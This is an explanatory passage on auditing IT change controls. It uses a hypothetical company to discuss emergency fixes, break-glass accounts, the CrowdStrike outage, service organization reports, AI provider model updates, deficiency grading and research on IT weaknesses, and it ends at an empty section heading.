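Averill's developers can't normally release changes, so someone has to give the developer access for the evening. Many companies keep a special account for this, sometimes called a firefighter or break-glass account.

At Averill, the developer enters the incident number in a password vault, and the on-call manager confirms the request. The vault lends her the account for four hours and then changes the password. While she works, the system copies her commands to a server she can't access. The next day, someone outside the development team compares the commands with the ticket.

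For those four hours, one person can both write and release a change, so the log review has to make up for the missing segregation of duties. The reviewer needs to know enough to notice if a ticket describes an edit to one program but the log also contains an edit to a supplier's bank details.

The time limit matters just as much, because if nobody changes the password afterwards, the developer keeps access that Averill meant to lend her for one evening. The auditor can compare the loans with the account's login history, as for any shared account, and check in the vault's settings that the password changes after each loan.

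### When the next release undoes the fix

The developer edited the live program, but the repository still holds the old code. Averill builds its next scheduled release from the repository and puts it live on 25 November, which overwrites her fix. If any order still lacks a currency code, the system will crash again and people will notice.

If purchasing staff have filled in the missing codes by then, the old program runs normally and nobody notices that the fix is gone. That is fortunate here, because the fix was a bad one. But if an emergency fix had corrected an invoice limit mistakenly set to 50% in the code, the next release would bring back the 50% limit, and no crash would reveal it.

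A comparison of the May and December code would also miss an overwritten fix, because the change was temporary. The auditor would find the November version only in the release log or the record of the emergency account. To test whether Averill copies its emergency fixes back, the auditor can look for each one in the repository and in the next release.

### Why ordinary work moves to the fast route

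Suppose an ordinary change at Averill takes nine days from request to release, and an emergency change takes three hours. A developer who has promised the sales team a new report by Friday has a reason to call the change an emergency. If nobody objects, colleagues will probably do the same the next month.

The person who labels a change an emergency often benefits from that label. Averill could have its service desk decide which changes are emergencies, or set the ticketing tool to reject emergency changes that don't cite an open incident. Neither is foolproof, because a developer can open an incident about a minor annoyance and then submit the fix as an emergency change.

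Later approval is also a weaker check than approval in advance. Rejecting a change before release causes a delay, but rejecting the November fix two days later means removing something that appears to work and risking another crash. Managers will therefore probably approve nearly every emergency change they see. The review is still worthwhile if they read the code and run the missing tests, because they can then order a better fix.

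Even a good review can't undo what happened while the change was live. If an emergency fix disabled the invoice check for every order and the review took ten days, about $1.1 million of Averill's $40 million in yearly purchases would go through without that check.

### The FCA's figures

The FCA's review of financial firms covered over 33,000 emergency changes in 2019, which it put at 3% to 5% of all changes. At some firms, the share was almost 20%.

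Firms with such a high share may have been using the emergency route for convenience, or their systems may have needed more urgent repairs because they were old. The FCA found a link between emergency changes and legacy technology, meaning outdated systems still in use. Its definition of emergency changes also includes urgent security patches, so a firm could have a high share because it responds quickly to new threats. In the FCA's earlier pilot, which used 2018 data from four firms, the average share was 7.5%.

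On average, 1.5% of emergency changes caused a new incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. The FCA offers two possible reasons why the rate for emergency changes was no higher, despite the skipped tests. Staff may not have recorded a new incident when a repair went wrong, because one was already open for the original fault. Or firms may have been more careful with emergency changes because they knew the risks. The published figures don't show which reason is right, but if it is the first, the true failure rate is higher than 1.5%.

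Incident counts don't show whether the changed systems processed transactions correctly. Averill's November fix would count as a success, although it left 60 orders without an invoice check. The incident rate also doesn't show how many of the 33,000 changes lacked the required approval.

### CrowdStrike's lighter route for urgent content

Some companies give a whole class of changes a faster route, even when nothing has broken. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) describes two routes for updating the company's sensor, the security software that runs on its customers' computers.

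CrowdStrike ran automated and manual tests on new program code, then released it to its own computers, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could stay one or two versions behind. Rapid Response Content, which tells the sensor what suspicious behavior to look for, had to keep up with attackers. CrowdStrike classed it as configuration data rather than code. It checked each new piece with an automated tool, the Content Validator, but did not release it in stages.

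An update of this kind made more than 8 million Windows computers restart repeatedly on 19 July 2024, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to sensor code the company had released in February. The definition of a new template for detecting attacks listed 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20. The tests missed the mismatch partly because they allowed any value in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read it. The updates CrowdStrike sent in March and April also allowed any value in that field and caused no trouble.

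One of the two pieces of content in the July update looked for a specific value in the 21st field. The validator passed it because its checks also assumed 21 inputs. The sensor then tried to read a value that wasn't there, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but at first people had to repair the affected computers by hand.

CrowdStrike calls this release part of "regular operations", and nobody was repairing a fault, so it was not an emergency change. But the company used a lighter process for such releases to make them faster, and its reasons for trusting the July content resemble benchmarking. It relied on a March stress test, the validator and the success of earlier updates. None of these was evidence about the 21st field, because nothing had used that field before.

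CrowdStrike has since added tests and a staged rollout for each new piece of content, and customers can now choose when and where to install it. A staged rollout would probably have confined the crashes to the first group of computers, though it would not have removed the fault.

Averill's auditor should therefore ask which kinds of change go through a lighter process and what those changes could break. These changes include those to the invoice limit in the settings table.

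### The auditor's tests

Averill labels 24 of its 400 changes as emergencies. An auditor who draws 25 changes at random from all 400 would draw one or two emergency changes on average, and has about a 20% chance of drawing none. It makes more sense to treat emergency changes as a separate group, which is small enough for the auditor to test in full.

Some urgent changes may not be labeled as emergencies. To find them, the auditor looks for releases that came before their approval and for checkouts of the emergency account that don't match any of the 24 labeled changes. This works only if the release log and the account's history are complete.

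Emergency changes make up 6% of all changes, a percentage the IIA lists among its common measures of a change process. It is most useful for comparing teams or years. If one team made 11 of the 24 emergency changes, most of them in the week after it missed a release date, that team's changes are a good place for the auditor to look.

The IIA's audit program also has auditors check that each emergency change in their sample was a response to a real emergency. For each of Averill's 24, the auditor looks for an incident that someone other than the developer reported before the fix went live. The auditor then reads the change to see whether it repairs only that fault, because a developer might add an unrelated feature to an urgent fix. If 6 of the 24 have no such incident, they were ordinary changes that skipped most of their testing, and the auditor needs to know whether any of them altered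 the purchasing program.

Next, the auditor lists the approvals still outstanding. On 31 December there are three, aged 1, 19 and 50 days. The first is within Averill's limit of two working days, but the other two are late, and the oldest is for the November fix.

A list from one day doesn't show how long the other 21 changes waited for approval, so the auditor also compares each approval date with the release date. If the systems manager approved nine of them on the same afternoon in December, and some had waited for months, Averill did not operate the control during those months. The auditor should also ask to see the tests that Averill ran after each release, because an approval without test results adds little assurance beyond the phone call.

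The November fix needs more audit work regardless of its paperwork, because it changed the invoice check and the May test doesn't cover the changed version. An auditor who relies on the check for the whole year can take every invoice that Averill paid against the 60 orders between 11 and 25 November and compare it with its order. This would probably take less time than working out who should have approved the fix.

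## Changes made by an outside provider

Many companies run their payroll or accounting on software that another company operates. Suppose Averill replaces its in-house purchasing system with one that a provider hosts for 600 customers. The invoice check is then part of the provider's program, which the provider's developers can change at any time. Averill's auditor can still test whether the system blocks payment of a $10,501 invoice. But the auditor can't read the provider's code or change records, so they can't compare the program in May with the program in December.

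The check still counts as one of Averill's controls. The PCAOB's *AS 2601* covers companies that use outside providers, known in the standard as service organizations. Under *AS 2601*, a provider's services are part of the customer's information system if, for example, they affect how the customer processes significant transactions. An auditor who can't get enough evidence about those services has to qualify the opinion on the accounts or decline to give one.

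Fujitsu ran Horizon for one customer, and Ernst & Young could test access to the system account by account. A provider with 600 customers won't want to give the same tickets to 600 auditors, so it usually hires one auditor, the service auditor, to examine its controls and write a service organization report for all the customers and their auditors.

### Choosing the right report

In the United States, a report on a provider's controls over its customers' financial reporting is called a System and Organization Controls (SOC) 1 report. The international equivalent is an ISAE 3402 report. A SOC 2 report covers one or more of security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Australia makes a similar distinction. According to *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, the AUASB's guidance for auditors who report on controls, reports on financial-reporting controls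 can serve as evidence in a customer's audit, while reports on security and similar subjects help customers manage the risks of outsourcing. A provider can also commission one report that serves both purposes.

Averill's auditor normally wants the SOC 1 report. A SOC 2 report on security might show that the provider keeps intruders out without covering whether the invoice check works. It could still help if it includes tests of the provider's controls over changes to the purchasing software.

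Both kinds of report come in two types. In a Type 1 report, the service auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls are well designed and in place on a certain date. For a Type 2 report, the service auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period. The PCAOB lets a customer's auditors use a Type 1 report to plan their work, but not as evidence that controls operated effectively. Customers can easily miss the difference, and the AUASB tells service auditors to consider, before accepting a Type 1 engagement, whether readers might take the report as assurance that the controls worked.

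### Inside one report

Most of these reports are confidential, but the US Treasury's inspector general has published one almost in full. Treasury OIG's *Report on the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's Description* (2025) is a SOC 1 Type 2 report on the Administrative Resource Center, which handles accounting, purchasing and personnel work for other federal agencies. The accounting firm KPMG carried out the examination, which covers the year to 30 June 2025.

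One of the report's 22 control objectives is that application changes are "authorized, tested, approved, and documented" according to the center's own policies. The center lists ten controls under this objective, and KPMG describes its test of each control and the result.

| Software | Control | KPMG's test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle accounting and purchasing systems | Staff test and approve a change before database administrators apply it | Inspected the tickets for a selection of changes | No exceptions |
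| The same systems, in an emergency | An on-call manager approves the change verbally, and administrators document it the next business day | Inspected tickets for an administrator's approval the next business day | No exceptions |
| Two timekeeping systems (one control each) | Staff test each vendor release, and a director approves it | Checked the installed version for releases during the year | No releases, so no conclusion |
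| oneARC, which handles agencies' requests and approvals | The center approves changes before release | Inspected the documents for 15 changes | No proof that all 15 had approval before release |

The 15 oneARC changes had approval records, but the records lacked the timestamps needed to show whether approval came before release. The center's management accepted the finding and promised to correct the problem. KPMG found no exceptions in the other seven controls.

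KPMG still concluded that the center's controls had achieved every objective, including the one for application changes, but did not explain how it weighed the oneARC exception. Perhaps it found the seven clean results sufficient, or gave weight to the approvals even though they were undated. A customer's auditor who read only the opinion would not know about the exception.

The exception matters much more to agencies that approve some of their invoices in oneARC than to those that approve them all on a different Treasury platform. The center checks for approval before it pays an invoice. An auditor who relies on the approvals in oneARC has to ask whether an untested or unapproved change could have altered how the system records them.

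The emergency control shows why the auditor should also read the tests. The manager's phone call is supposed to come before the release, but KPMG tested for an administrator's next-day approval, so a clean result doesn't show that anyone made the call.

Service auditors sometimes refuse to give a clean opinion. The National Finance Center, a payroll processor in the US Department of Agriculture, received a qualified opinion for fiscal year 2006, according to USDA OIG's *Office of the Chief Financial Officer/National Finance Center General Controls Review*. Its controls over application changes were among those that had not worked effectively.

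### How the customer's auditor judges the report

Paragraphs B17 to B27 of *AS 2201* cover the use of these reports in an audit of internal control. The PCAOB has the auditor assess the period the tests covered, the scope of the examination and the results.

Suppose the report on Averill's provider covers the year to 30 September. Averill's year ends on 31 December, so nobody has tested the provider's controls for the last three months. If the gap is significant, the auditor must ask Averill's managers whether they know of any changes in those controls. Signs of a change could include a notice from the provider, new contacts there, a report in a different format, or processing errors. Many providers also send a "bridge letter" stating that their controls haven't changed since the report, but this is only the provider's own claim.

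When a provider sells several products, an auditor can easily mistake which ones the service auditor's report covers. If the report covers the provider's payroll and general ledger software but not its purchasing software, it contains no evidence about Averill's invoice check. The auditor also has to check that the service auditor tested the controls Averill depends on.

The auditor must also ask about the service auditor's reputation, competence and independence. The service auditor has to be independent of the provider, but PCAOB rules don't require independence from every customer. Averill's auditor can discuss the tests with the service auditor or read the audit program, but remains responsible for evaluating the evidence. The PCAOB doesn't let the auditor refer to the service auditor's report in the opinion on Averill's controls, so the auditor can't share responsibility for that opinion.

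Sometimes the report isn't enough, for instance because the gap is long or the provider has made mistakes. The auditor can then ask the provider for specific information through Averill, have a service auditor do more tests, or visit the provider.

The auditor may also be able to rely on Averill's own controls over the provider. In the PCAOB's payroll example, a company recalculates some of the provider's payroll figures itself, and its auditor tests that control instead. Averill's finance team could similarly export the paid invoices each month and compare them with its own copy of the orders. This would catch an invoice that got past the 5% limit no matter what the provider had changed.

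### When nobody reads the release notes

Some of the provider's controls work only if the customer operates controls of its own, which auditors call complementary user entity controls. For example, a provider can restrict access to people the customer has approved, but it needs the customer to report when one of them leaves.

Suppose the provider's new release, due on 1 April, replaces the single invoice limit with a separate limit for each group of suppliers. A supplier in no group has no limit. The provider explains this in the release notes and tells customers to assign every supplier to a group before the release. The provider authorizes, tests and approves the change, and the software works as the notes describe.

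Averill's copy of the notes goes to the mailbox of an employee who left in January. On 1 April, 140 of Averill's suppliers have no group, and the system starts paying their invoices regardless of the amount. If those suppliers account for a tenth of Averill's $40 million in yearly purchases, the system will pay them about $3 million without the check by the end of December.

The service auditor might well select this release for testing, and would find no exception. The provider's report may also include a statement that customers should review release notes and update their settings. Under paragraph B22, Averill's auditor should then evaluate whether Averill does so. The auditor can ask who receives the notes, pick three or four releases, and look for evidence, beyond an email marked as read, that someone worked out what each one meant for Averill's settings.

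The list of customer controls may not mention software changes. Treasury OIG's published report lists about 50 customer controls, such as approving invoices and reviewing who has access, but none under the objective for application changes. An agency could carry out all of them without assigning anyone to track changes to the software.

The Administrative Resource Center reviews releases from its own software vendors. Oracle sends it release notes with each standard release, and the center's staff run test scripts in a separate environment before the release goes live. Averill may not be able to delay a release for testing if its provider updates all 600 customers on the same night. It could still try the new version beforehand if the provider offers a preview, or test the invoice check the next morning.

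### Subcontractors outside the report

A provider may use subcontractors of its own. Averill's provider, for example, might rent its servers from one company and buy its currency conversion from another. The PCAOB's auditing interpretation *AI 18* describes two ways to handle subcontractors. Under the inclusive method, the service auditor also examines the subcontractor's relevant controls. Under the carve-out method, the report describes what the subcontractor does but leaves out its controls. The provider chooses the method and ordinarily doesn't have to name the subcontractor.

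The Administrative Resource Center carved out all of its subcontractors, so KPMG did not test their controls. KPMG's opinion holds only if those controls worked. Oracle's staff administer the databases behind the accounting system. The center assumes that Oracle properly authorizes its code, configuration changes and patches, and it makes a similar assumption about Salesforce, which hosts oneARC.

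The customer's auditor usually looks for the subcontractor's own report to fill such a gap. The center relies on the National Finance Center for payroll, and USDA OIG's *Independent Service Auditor's Report on National Finance Center's Description* (2025) contains a clean opinion for the nine months to 30 June 2025. The inspector general withheld the rest of the report because it contains sensitive information, so outsiders can't see which controls the service auditor tested or whether there were exceptions.

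Both reports end on 30 June, but the federal financial year runs to 30 September. An agency's auditor who has both full reports still needs evidence from each organization about July, August and September. The payroll processor may also have carved its own subcontractors out of its report.

### What a clean report leaves open

If the report on Averill's provider covers the right software for the whole year, with no exceptions or carve-outs, Averill's auditor has good evidence that the provider generally tests and approves its changes. But to benchmark the invoice check, the auditor must also verify that the check itself hasn't changed, and a service organization report is a poor source for that.

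The service auditor's report doesn't normally list the releases. The provider's description may mention important changes to the system during the period, but it is written for all customers and won't record every edit to the purchasing software. KPMG didn't name any releases in its tests of application changes.

The timekeeping systems are an exception. They had no releases, so KPMG couldn't conclude whether the controls over releases worked. For an auditor who wants to know whether a calculation in those systems stayed the same, the lack of releases is stronger evidence than a test of 25 changes that found no problems. The vendor's program apparently didn't change, though the settings could still have changed.

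The service auditor also samples changes across the whole service. Say the provider made 2,000 changes in the year, 40 of which affected the purchasing software. A random sample of 25 has about a 60% chance of including none of those 40. If just one change altered the invoice check, the sample has a little over a 1% chance of including it.

Averill's auditor may not know the size of the sample. Under the PCAOB's interpretation, a service auditor must state whether the items tested were a sample, but need not give the size of the population, and must give the sample size only when there are relevant exceptions. For most of the change controls, KPMG wrote only that it had tested "a selection". The size matters because a sample of 5 with no exceptions would only put the exception rate below about 45%, while a sample of 25 with none would put it below about 11%.

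KPMG selected its sample of Oracle changes from the center's ticketing tools, so it would have missed any change without a ticket. Treasury OIG's published report states that KPMG evaluated whether the lists it received were complete and accurate, and gives examples of how, such as inspecting the query behind a list. But the report doesn't specify which method KPMG used for the list of changes, or whether anyone compared that list with the live system.

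For a check as simple as Averill's, it is probably best to drop benchmarking and test the check directly every year, close to 31 December, since the auditor can do that without the provider's code. The auditor then needs the service organization report only as evidence for the months between tests.

### Changes that customers don't track

Customers could make up for some of this by keeping their own record of the provider's changes. In its review of technology changes in 2019, the FCA found that most of the participating financial firms did not track changes by third parties, even though third-party teams did over 30% of the firms' development work. Firms said tracking was difficult because third parties often didn't tell customers about changes. People at the FCA's workshops suggested using contracts to require clearer notice.

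The FCA also found that third-party failures accounted for 18% of the incidents all regulated firms reported to it that year, and that 22% of those failures came from a change the third party had made. That is about 4% of all reported incidents, or roughly 40 if the percentages apply to the nearly 1,000 material incidents the FCA counted in 2019.

The true number could be higher, because a firm that doesn't know its provider released a new version may not connect the release with a later failure. The number also covers mostly disruptions that somebody noticed. Averill's missing supplier groups, for example, would cause no outage, and the provider would have no failure to report.

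### What an AI provider's certificate covers

Suppose Averill also pays an AI provider to read scanned invoices and enter the amounts. In October the provider replaces the model, and the new one sometimes counts delivery charges twice. It reads a $10,000 invoice that includes $200 for delivery as $10,200. The invoice check accepts the amount because it is below $10,500, and Averill overpays by $200.

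There has been no break-in, outage or leak, so a SOC 2 report on security, availability and confidentiality could correctly be clean for October. Of SOC 2's five subjects, processing integrity is the most relevant, because it concerns whether the system processes information completely and accurately. Even then, the service auditor would test the provider's controls rather than compare the old model's answers with the new one's.

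Providers usually share full SOC 2 reports only with customers who agree to keep them confidential. The AUASB explains that detailed tests and deficiencies can help competitors or attackers, and it describes a short form that leaves them out and is suitable for publication. Outsiders therefore have to rely on whatever scope statement the provider publishes. If it gives only the products, subjects and dates, they can't tell whether the change controls apply to the model itself or just to the website and servers around it.

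If Averill has the full report, its auditor should check whether the provider's description of its system includes the model, and whether the provider treats new weights, instructions or filters as changes that need testing and approval. If it does, the auditor should look at what the tests measure. Testing whether the new model responds quickly and refuses dangerous requests would not reveal the delivery charges.

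Some AI providers also hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate covers the organization's management system, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments, within a stated scope that can include how the provider updates its models. But the certificate isn't a test of any model, so it doesn't show that October's model reads invoices as well as September's did.

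Averill could run its own weekly test of the service, using 200 old invoices with known totals, including some with delivery charges. This would give it a good chance of catching the fault even if the provider never announced the new model.

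## What weak general controls say about the financial statements

Averill's auditor matches the year's 400 releases to tickets and finds 20 without one, 3 of which nobody can explain. The controls over changes have failed, so the auditor can no longer carry the May test of the invoice check forward to December, even though the check may still be working correctly.

The check probably still works. Suppose five changes in the year could have affected it, and bad habits raised the risk from each to 1%, ten times the earlier illustrative figure. There would still be a 95% chance that the check works after all five. But if Averill has 60 automated controls in the same position, we would expect about three to be broken, and the auditor doesn't know which.

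### What the auditor can do next

If the auditor discovers the failure in August, they can retest the check immediately and on several later dates. In January it's too late to put a test invoice through September's system, unless Averill kept a copy of the program and its settings. Repeated tests can also miss short failures. Four tests spread evenly over the year have a 15% chance of catching a fault that lasts two weeks, and monthly tests have 46%.

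Records of real invoices can fill some of the gaps. If the database shows that the system blocked ten or more invoices every month, all over the limit, the check was running for at least part of each month. A month with no blocked invoices needs an explanation.

If Averill keeps monthly backups, the auditor can also compare the code month by month and may find temporary changes that comparing May with December would miss.

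When an access control fails, the auditor can find out whether anyone used the access it should have blocked. BDO's *Evaluating Internal Control Deficiencies*, an accounting firm's guide for managers, gives the example of a user who could both prepare and post journal entries. The company can search for every entry that had the same preparer and reviewer.

Finally, the auditor can extend the substantive tests, for instance by comparing every paid invoice with its order. If the failed control also let staff edit orders in the database, the auditor should use the suppliers' copies of the orders. The lists used in other tests may be unreliable too. BDO tells managers that, after a general control fails, they should reassess all the reports and data their controls use and consider whether someone needs to check them by hand.

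These tests may satisfy the auditor that the accounts are right, but they don't fix Averill's controls, because the auditor's work isn't part of them. The auditor could therefore approve the accounts and still report a material weakness in those controls.

A check by Averill's own staff might count in its favor. KPMG's *Internal control over financial reporting* (2025), a handbook for managers, treats automated controls that depend on a failed general control as deficient too, unless another general control covers the same risk. That other control can be ad hoc. BDO asks whether the substitute worked while the deficiency existed, so a review that Averill first thinks of in January would only weakly support an opinion on its controls at 31 December.

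### Grading a failure by what depends on it

Companies and auditors grade deficiencies by severity. A significant deficiency is less severe than a material weakness but important enough to deserve the attention of those who oversee the company's financial reporting. A deficiency in a general control is difficult to grade because the control has no direct effect on any figure in the accounts.

In 2004, nine accounting firms published a framework that graded general-control deficiencies by their effect on the controls that depend on them. According to *Auditors Issue Joint Framework for Evaluating Internal Control Deficiencies* (2005), the third and final version added other controls with company-wide effects and explained how to judge deficiencies together. Neither the SEC nor the PCAOB formally adopted the framework.

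After the PCAOB replaced Auditing Standard No. 2, the Institute of Internal Auditors' *GAIT for IT General Control Deficiency Assessment* (2008) updated the approach. To choose which general controls to test, GAIT (short for Guide to the Assessment of IT Risk) starts from the accounts and works down. To grade a failure, the assessor follows the same chain upwards and asks three questions:

1. Did the failure defeat the purpose of the general controls, such as keeping unapproved changes out of the live system?
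2. If so, is there a reasonable possibility that an automated control or important report will stop working as designed?
3. If so, is there a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will go undetected?

A failure is a material weakness only if the answer to all three questions is yes. KPMG explains "reasonable possibility" as anything more than remote, so the threshold is low.

On the first question, one control can make up for a weakness in another. In an example from the guide, a company's controller often fails to approve requests for changes to the general ledger. But a change board reviews every change and the accounting department tests it, so the company may still be keeping unapproved changes out. This doesn't help Averill, whose three unexplained changes may have bypassed every review.

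The second question depends partly on whether anyone would notice the failure. If an untested network update takes down the servers, staff will know within minutes. A broken invoice check may go unnoticed because it stops fewer payments than before.

The guide is inconsistent about how likely detection has to be. The test in that step's heading is whether there is a reasonable possibility that normal operations would reveal the failure, but the test in the explanation is whether there is a reasonable possibility that they would not. A fault with an even chance of discovery would meet both tests. The explanation's test is better, because a material weakness is about errors that nobody catches.

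For the third question, suppose a misstatement of $1 million would be material for Averill. If the finance team compares every payment above $5,000 with the supplier's copy of the order, a broken invoice check probably can't cause a misstatement that large.

The assessor must also consider failures together. The Institute of Internal Auditors gives the example of two unrelated controls, each with a 10% chance of causing a $1 million error. The chance of both errors, totaling $2 million, is 1%, but the chance of at least one is 19%, which matters more if $1 million is already material. When the same poor change process supports both controls, the failures are related, so the chance of both errors could be much higher than 1%.

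Under KPMG's handbook, auditors similarly grade a general-control deficiency by the combined severity of the deficiencies it causes in dependent controls. They also consider how close the failure is to the data. A weakness in the application or database is more likely to affect a control directly than one in the network, where other controls may stand in between.

This grading leaves plenty of room for argument. A participant in the GAIT project recalled on the website of IT Revolution, a publisher, that managers would use something called "Chart 3" to argue their way out of audit findings. The same author describes a case in which a manual reconciliation, not an IT control, caught the errors. Such a reconciliation can justify a less severe grade if somebody has tested it. The GAIT guide puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the failure of a key control is not a material weakness.

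### A material weakness without a known error

If all 60 of Averill's automated controls pass a direct test in December and the accounts contain no errors, the failed change controls may have done no harm, but that doesn't determine how the deficiency is graded.

SEC staff have repeatedly reminded companies that the severity of a control deficiency doesn't depend on whether an error has actually occurred, according to Deloitte's *Internal Control Over Financial Reporting*. When an error has occurred, its size doesn't limit the severity. The SEC's chief accountant (2023) called this the "could factor", which covers all the transactions exposed to the deficiency. If Averill finds one $4,000 overpayment, the assessment still has to start from its $40 million of purchases.

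KPMG gives the example of a company that triples in size through acquisitions while its accounting department struggles to keep up. Its managers see no misstatements and decide that the staff shortage isn't a material weakness. Material errors then come to light, and the company has to restate its accounts. In KPMG's view, the managers had misjudged the weakness even before anyone found the errors.

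If every Averill developer can release changes and delete the log entries, Averill has no way to prevent or detect a damaging change. Sixty successful tests in December show that the automated controls worked then, but a developer could break them the next day. KPMG tells managers to consider such future consequences as well as the automated controls that have already failed. An auditor could reasonably call this a material weakness even if no automated control has failed and the figures are correct.

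But a failure that affects many systems isn't automatically a material weakness, because another control may compensate for it. If Averill's finance team checks every large payment against documents from outside the system, the remaining risk may be small. The check must be precise enough and serve the same purpose as the failed control. Mondaq's *SEC accounting fellows address evaluation of internal control over financial reporting* reports that SEC staff have objected when managers relied on compensating controls that had already failed to catch a material misstatement.

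### How many companies disclose IT weaknesses

Few companies have disclosed material weaknesses in IT. The magazine CFO used data from the research firm Audit Analytics to count IT weaknesses among companies whose publicly traded shares were worth at least $75 million. It found them at 102 companies (3.6%) in 2004, 66 (1.5%) in 2008 and 41 (less than 1%) in 2009.

Better controls may explain some of the fall in reported IT weaknesses, but the PCAOB also changed its rules in 2007, and auditors who concentrate on the controls that matter most to the accounts may report fewer IT weaknesses in the same systems. Companies may also leave IT problems out of their disclosures. Compliance Week reported on an analysis of disclosures by 329 companies, mostly made before the new audits of controls took effect. Only about 5% of the disclosures concerned IT, and the analysis suggested that companies were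 probably understating the problem.

KPMG's *IT controls and ICFR* (2024) cites an Audit Analytics review of the years 2004 to 2022, which found that IT had for the first time become the most common issue in auditors' adverse opinions on internal control. The ranking covers only companies that received adverse opinions, so it doesn't show what share of all companies have an IT weakness. IT could also have reached the top because other problems became less common.

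### Studies of misstatements, restatements and forecasts

In *SOX 404 Reported Internal Control Weaknesses*, Klamm and Watson (2009) studied companies' reports on their controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Companies with IT-related weaknesses reported more material weaknesses and more misstated accounts than companies whose weaknesses didn't involve IT. Because both groups had weak controls, this comparison is more informative than one with companies whose controls were sound.

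*IT Does Matter* (Kim, Richardson and Watson, 2018) found that, compared with other material weaknesses, IT weaknesses took longer to repair and were associated with more later restatements, less accurate forecasts, higher audit fees and lower earnings quality. Executives were also more likely to lose their jobs.

Li, Peters and colleagues (2010) studied the forecasts in more detail in *The Consequences of Information Technology Control Weaknesses on Management Information Systems*. They reasoned that managers who get poor information from their systems will make poor predictions. Of 11,528 reports on internal control for 2004 to 2006, they kept the 3,025 for which they had the necessary data, including management's forecast of yearly earnings. They measured each forecast's error as a percentage of the share price.

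| | Effective controls | IT material weakness | Other material weakness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Company-years | 2,708 | 40 | 277 |
| Average forecast error, as a share of the share price | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| Reported a loss | 8% | 38% | 20% |
| Used one of the four largest audit firms | 93% | 55% | 91% |

The table also shows how different the companies were. After adjusting for size, losses, volatile cash flows and other differences, Li and colleagues found that an IT weakness was associated with 2.5 percentage points of extra error, compared with 0.4 points for other weaknesses. For a $40 share, that is $1.00 compared with 16 cents.

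They then compared 1,444 pairs of consecutive years to see whether forecast errors changed when the controls did. When a company newly disclosed an IT weakness, its error rose by 3.1 points relative to companies with no IT weakness in either year. When a company no longer reported one, its error fell by 0.7 points, which was just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

Li and colleagues also divided the IT weaknesses into three types. Data processing weaknesses had the strongest link with forecast errors, and access weaknesses had a smaller one. Weaknesses in the structure and use of systems were associated with *better* forecasts after accounting for the other two types. It's hard to see why a badly structured system would improve a forecast, so this may just reflect how few cases there were. In the journal version, Li, Peters and colleagues (2012) again found the strongest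 link for data processing.

That result is the closest of these to change control, but its data-processing group combined poor change management with problems in developing and maintaining programs and in the wider control framework. A company can also forecast its earnings badly without misstating them. Averill, for example, could miss its forecast because a large customer left and still report its earnings correctly.

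### Do weak IT controls cause the errors?

One problem is that companies often disclose a material weakness because an error has been found. According to KPMG, SEC staff treat a restatement for a material misstatement as an indicator of a material weakness. They treat a material misstatement the same way if the auditor found it and the company's controls would have missed it. Companies with known errors are therefore much more likely to report weaknesses.

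Suppose Averill were listed and forecast earnings of $2.00 a share from figures that a software fault had inflated. The auditor finds the fault in December, and Averill reports $1.50 and discloses an IT weakness. The data then show a large forecast error and an IT weakness in the same year. Poor change control may have caused the fault, but another company with equally poor change control, whose software kept working, may disclose nothing and be counted as having no weakness. The study would then exaggerate how often the weakness leads to an error.

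This could also explain why forecasts worsened sharply when companies first disclosed an IT weakness but improved much less when they stopped reporting one. Another possible explanation is that forecasts recover slowly after a repair.

Some of the companies classified as having effective controls had material weaknesses. *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* examined 56 companies that reported material weaknesses only when they amended their original reports. A researcher who used the original reports would have put all 56 in the group with effective controls.

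Restatements that follow the disclosure of a weakness are better evidence, because the weakness was known first. Even then, the error may be older than the disclosure, and auditors probably look harder at a company with a known weakness.

Companies with weak IT controls also tend to have other problems. In Li and colleagues' sample, they were smaller and more often lost money. The researchers adjusted for size and losses, but not for the skill of the accounting staff or the IT budget. A company that can't afford good programmers may not be able to afford good accountants either. It would then have both poor change controls and wrong figures, even if neither caused the other.

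The same problem affects the finding that IT weaknesses take longer to repair. *The impact of Sarbanes-Oxley on internal control remediation* followed companies with weaknesses in 2004 into the next year and found that larger and more profitable companies were more likely to have fixed them. The longer repair times may therefore be partly due to the size and profitability of the companies that have IT weaknesses.

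Change control is also hard to separate from access and staffing. KPMG (2024) observes that material weaknesses in change management often arise because developers can release their own changes, and that companies short of staff struggle to divide duties. One researcher could code such a case as a change weakness, another as an access weakness, and a third as a lack of staff.

The studies give auditors a reason to examine the accounts of a company with an IT weakness more closely, but they don't show how many misstatements better change control would prevent.

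### What a study of change control would need

To answer that question, researchers would have to identify the weaknesses before anyone knew about the errors. Public disclosures are a poor source because they cover only the most severe weaknesses. Audit firms' files would be better because they also record ordinary deficiencies and the tests that found them. However, the firms would have to agree to share confidential client information.

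The researchers would then classify each failure by what went wrong, such as an unrecorded release, a missing test or a late approval. They would record separately whether developers had too much access and whether the IT department was understaffed. They would also need the number of changes to each program, because a poor change process does little harm to a program that nobody changes.

Other researchers who didn't know the grades would measure the outcome by testing the automated controls directly on several dates and looking for misstatements in the transactions those controls handle. A control failure and a misstatement should count as separate results, since either can occur without the other.

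The best comparison would be between systems in the same company. If Averill managed changes well in payroll but badly in purchasing, both systems would have the same senior management and accounting department. But they might differ in age and complexity, so a stronger study would follow a company that improved change controls in one system at a time, in random order.

Such a study would have to be large. Suppose 2% of automated controls break in a year under good change control and 4% under poor change control. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 1,140 controls in each group, and more if many came from the same companies. With only 40 in each group, they would expect to find one or two broken controls under poor change control and one or none under good change control.

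## What inspectors find when they check auditors' work

Researchers seldom see audit firms' files, but PCAOB inspectors read some of them every year. If Averill were a listed company, inspectors might read its auditor's file on the invoice check. The inspectors' reports describe how auditors tested general controls and where the auditors' reasoning had gaps.

### What a Part I.A finding means

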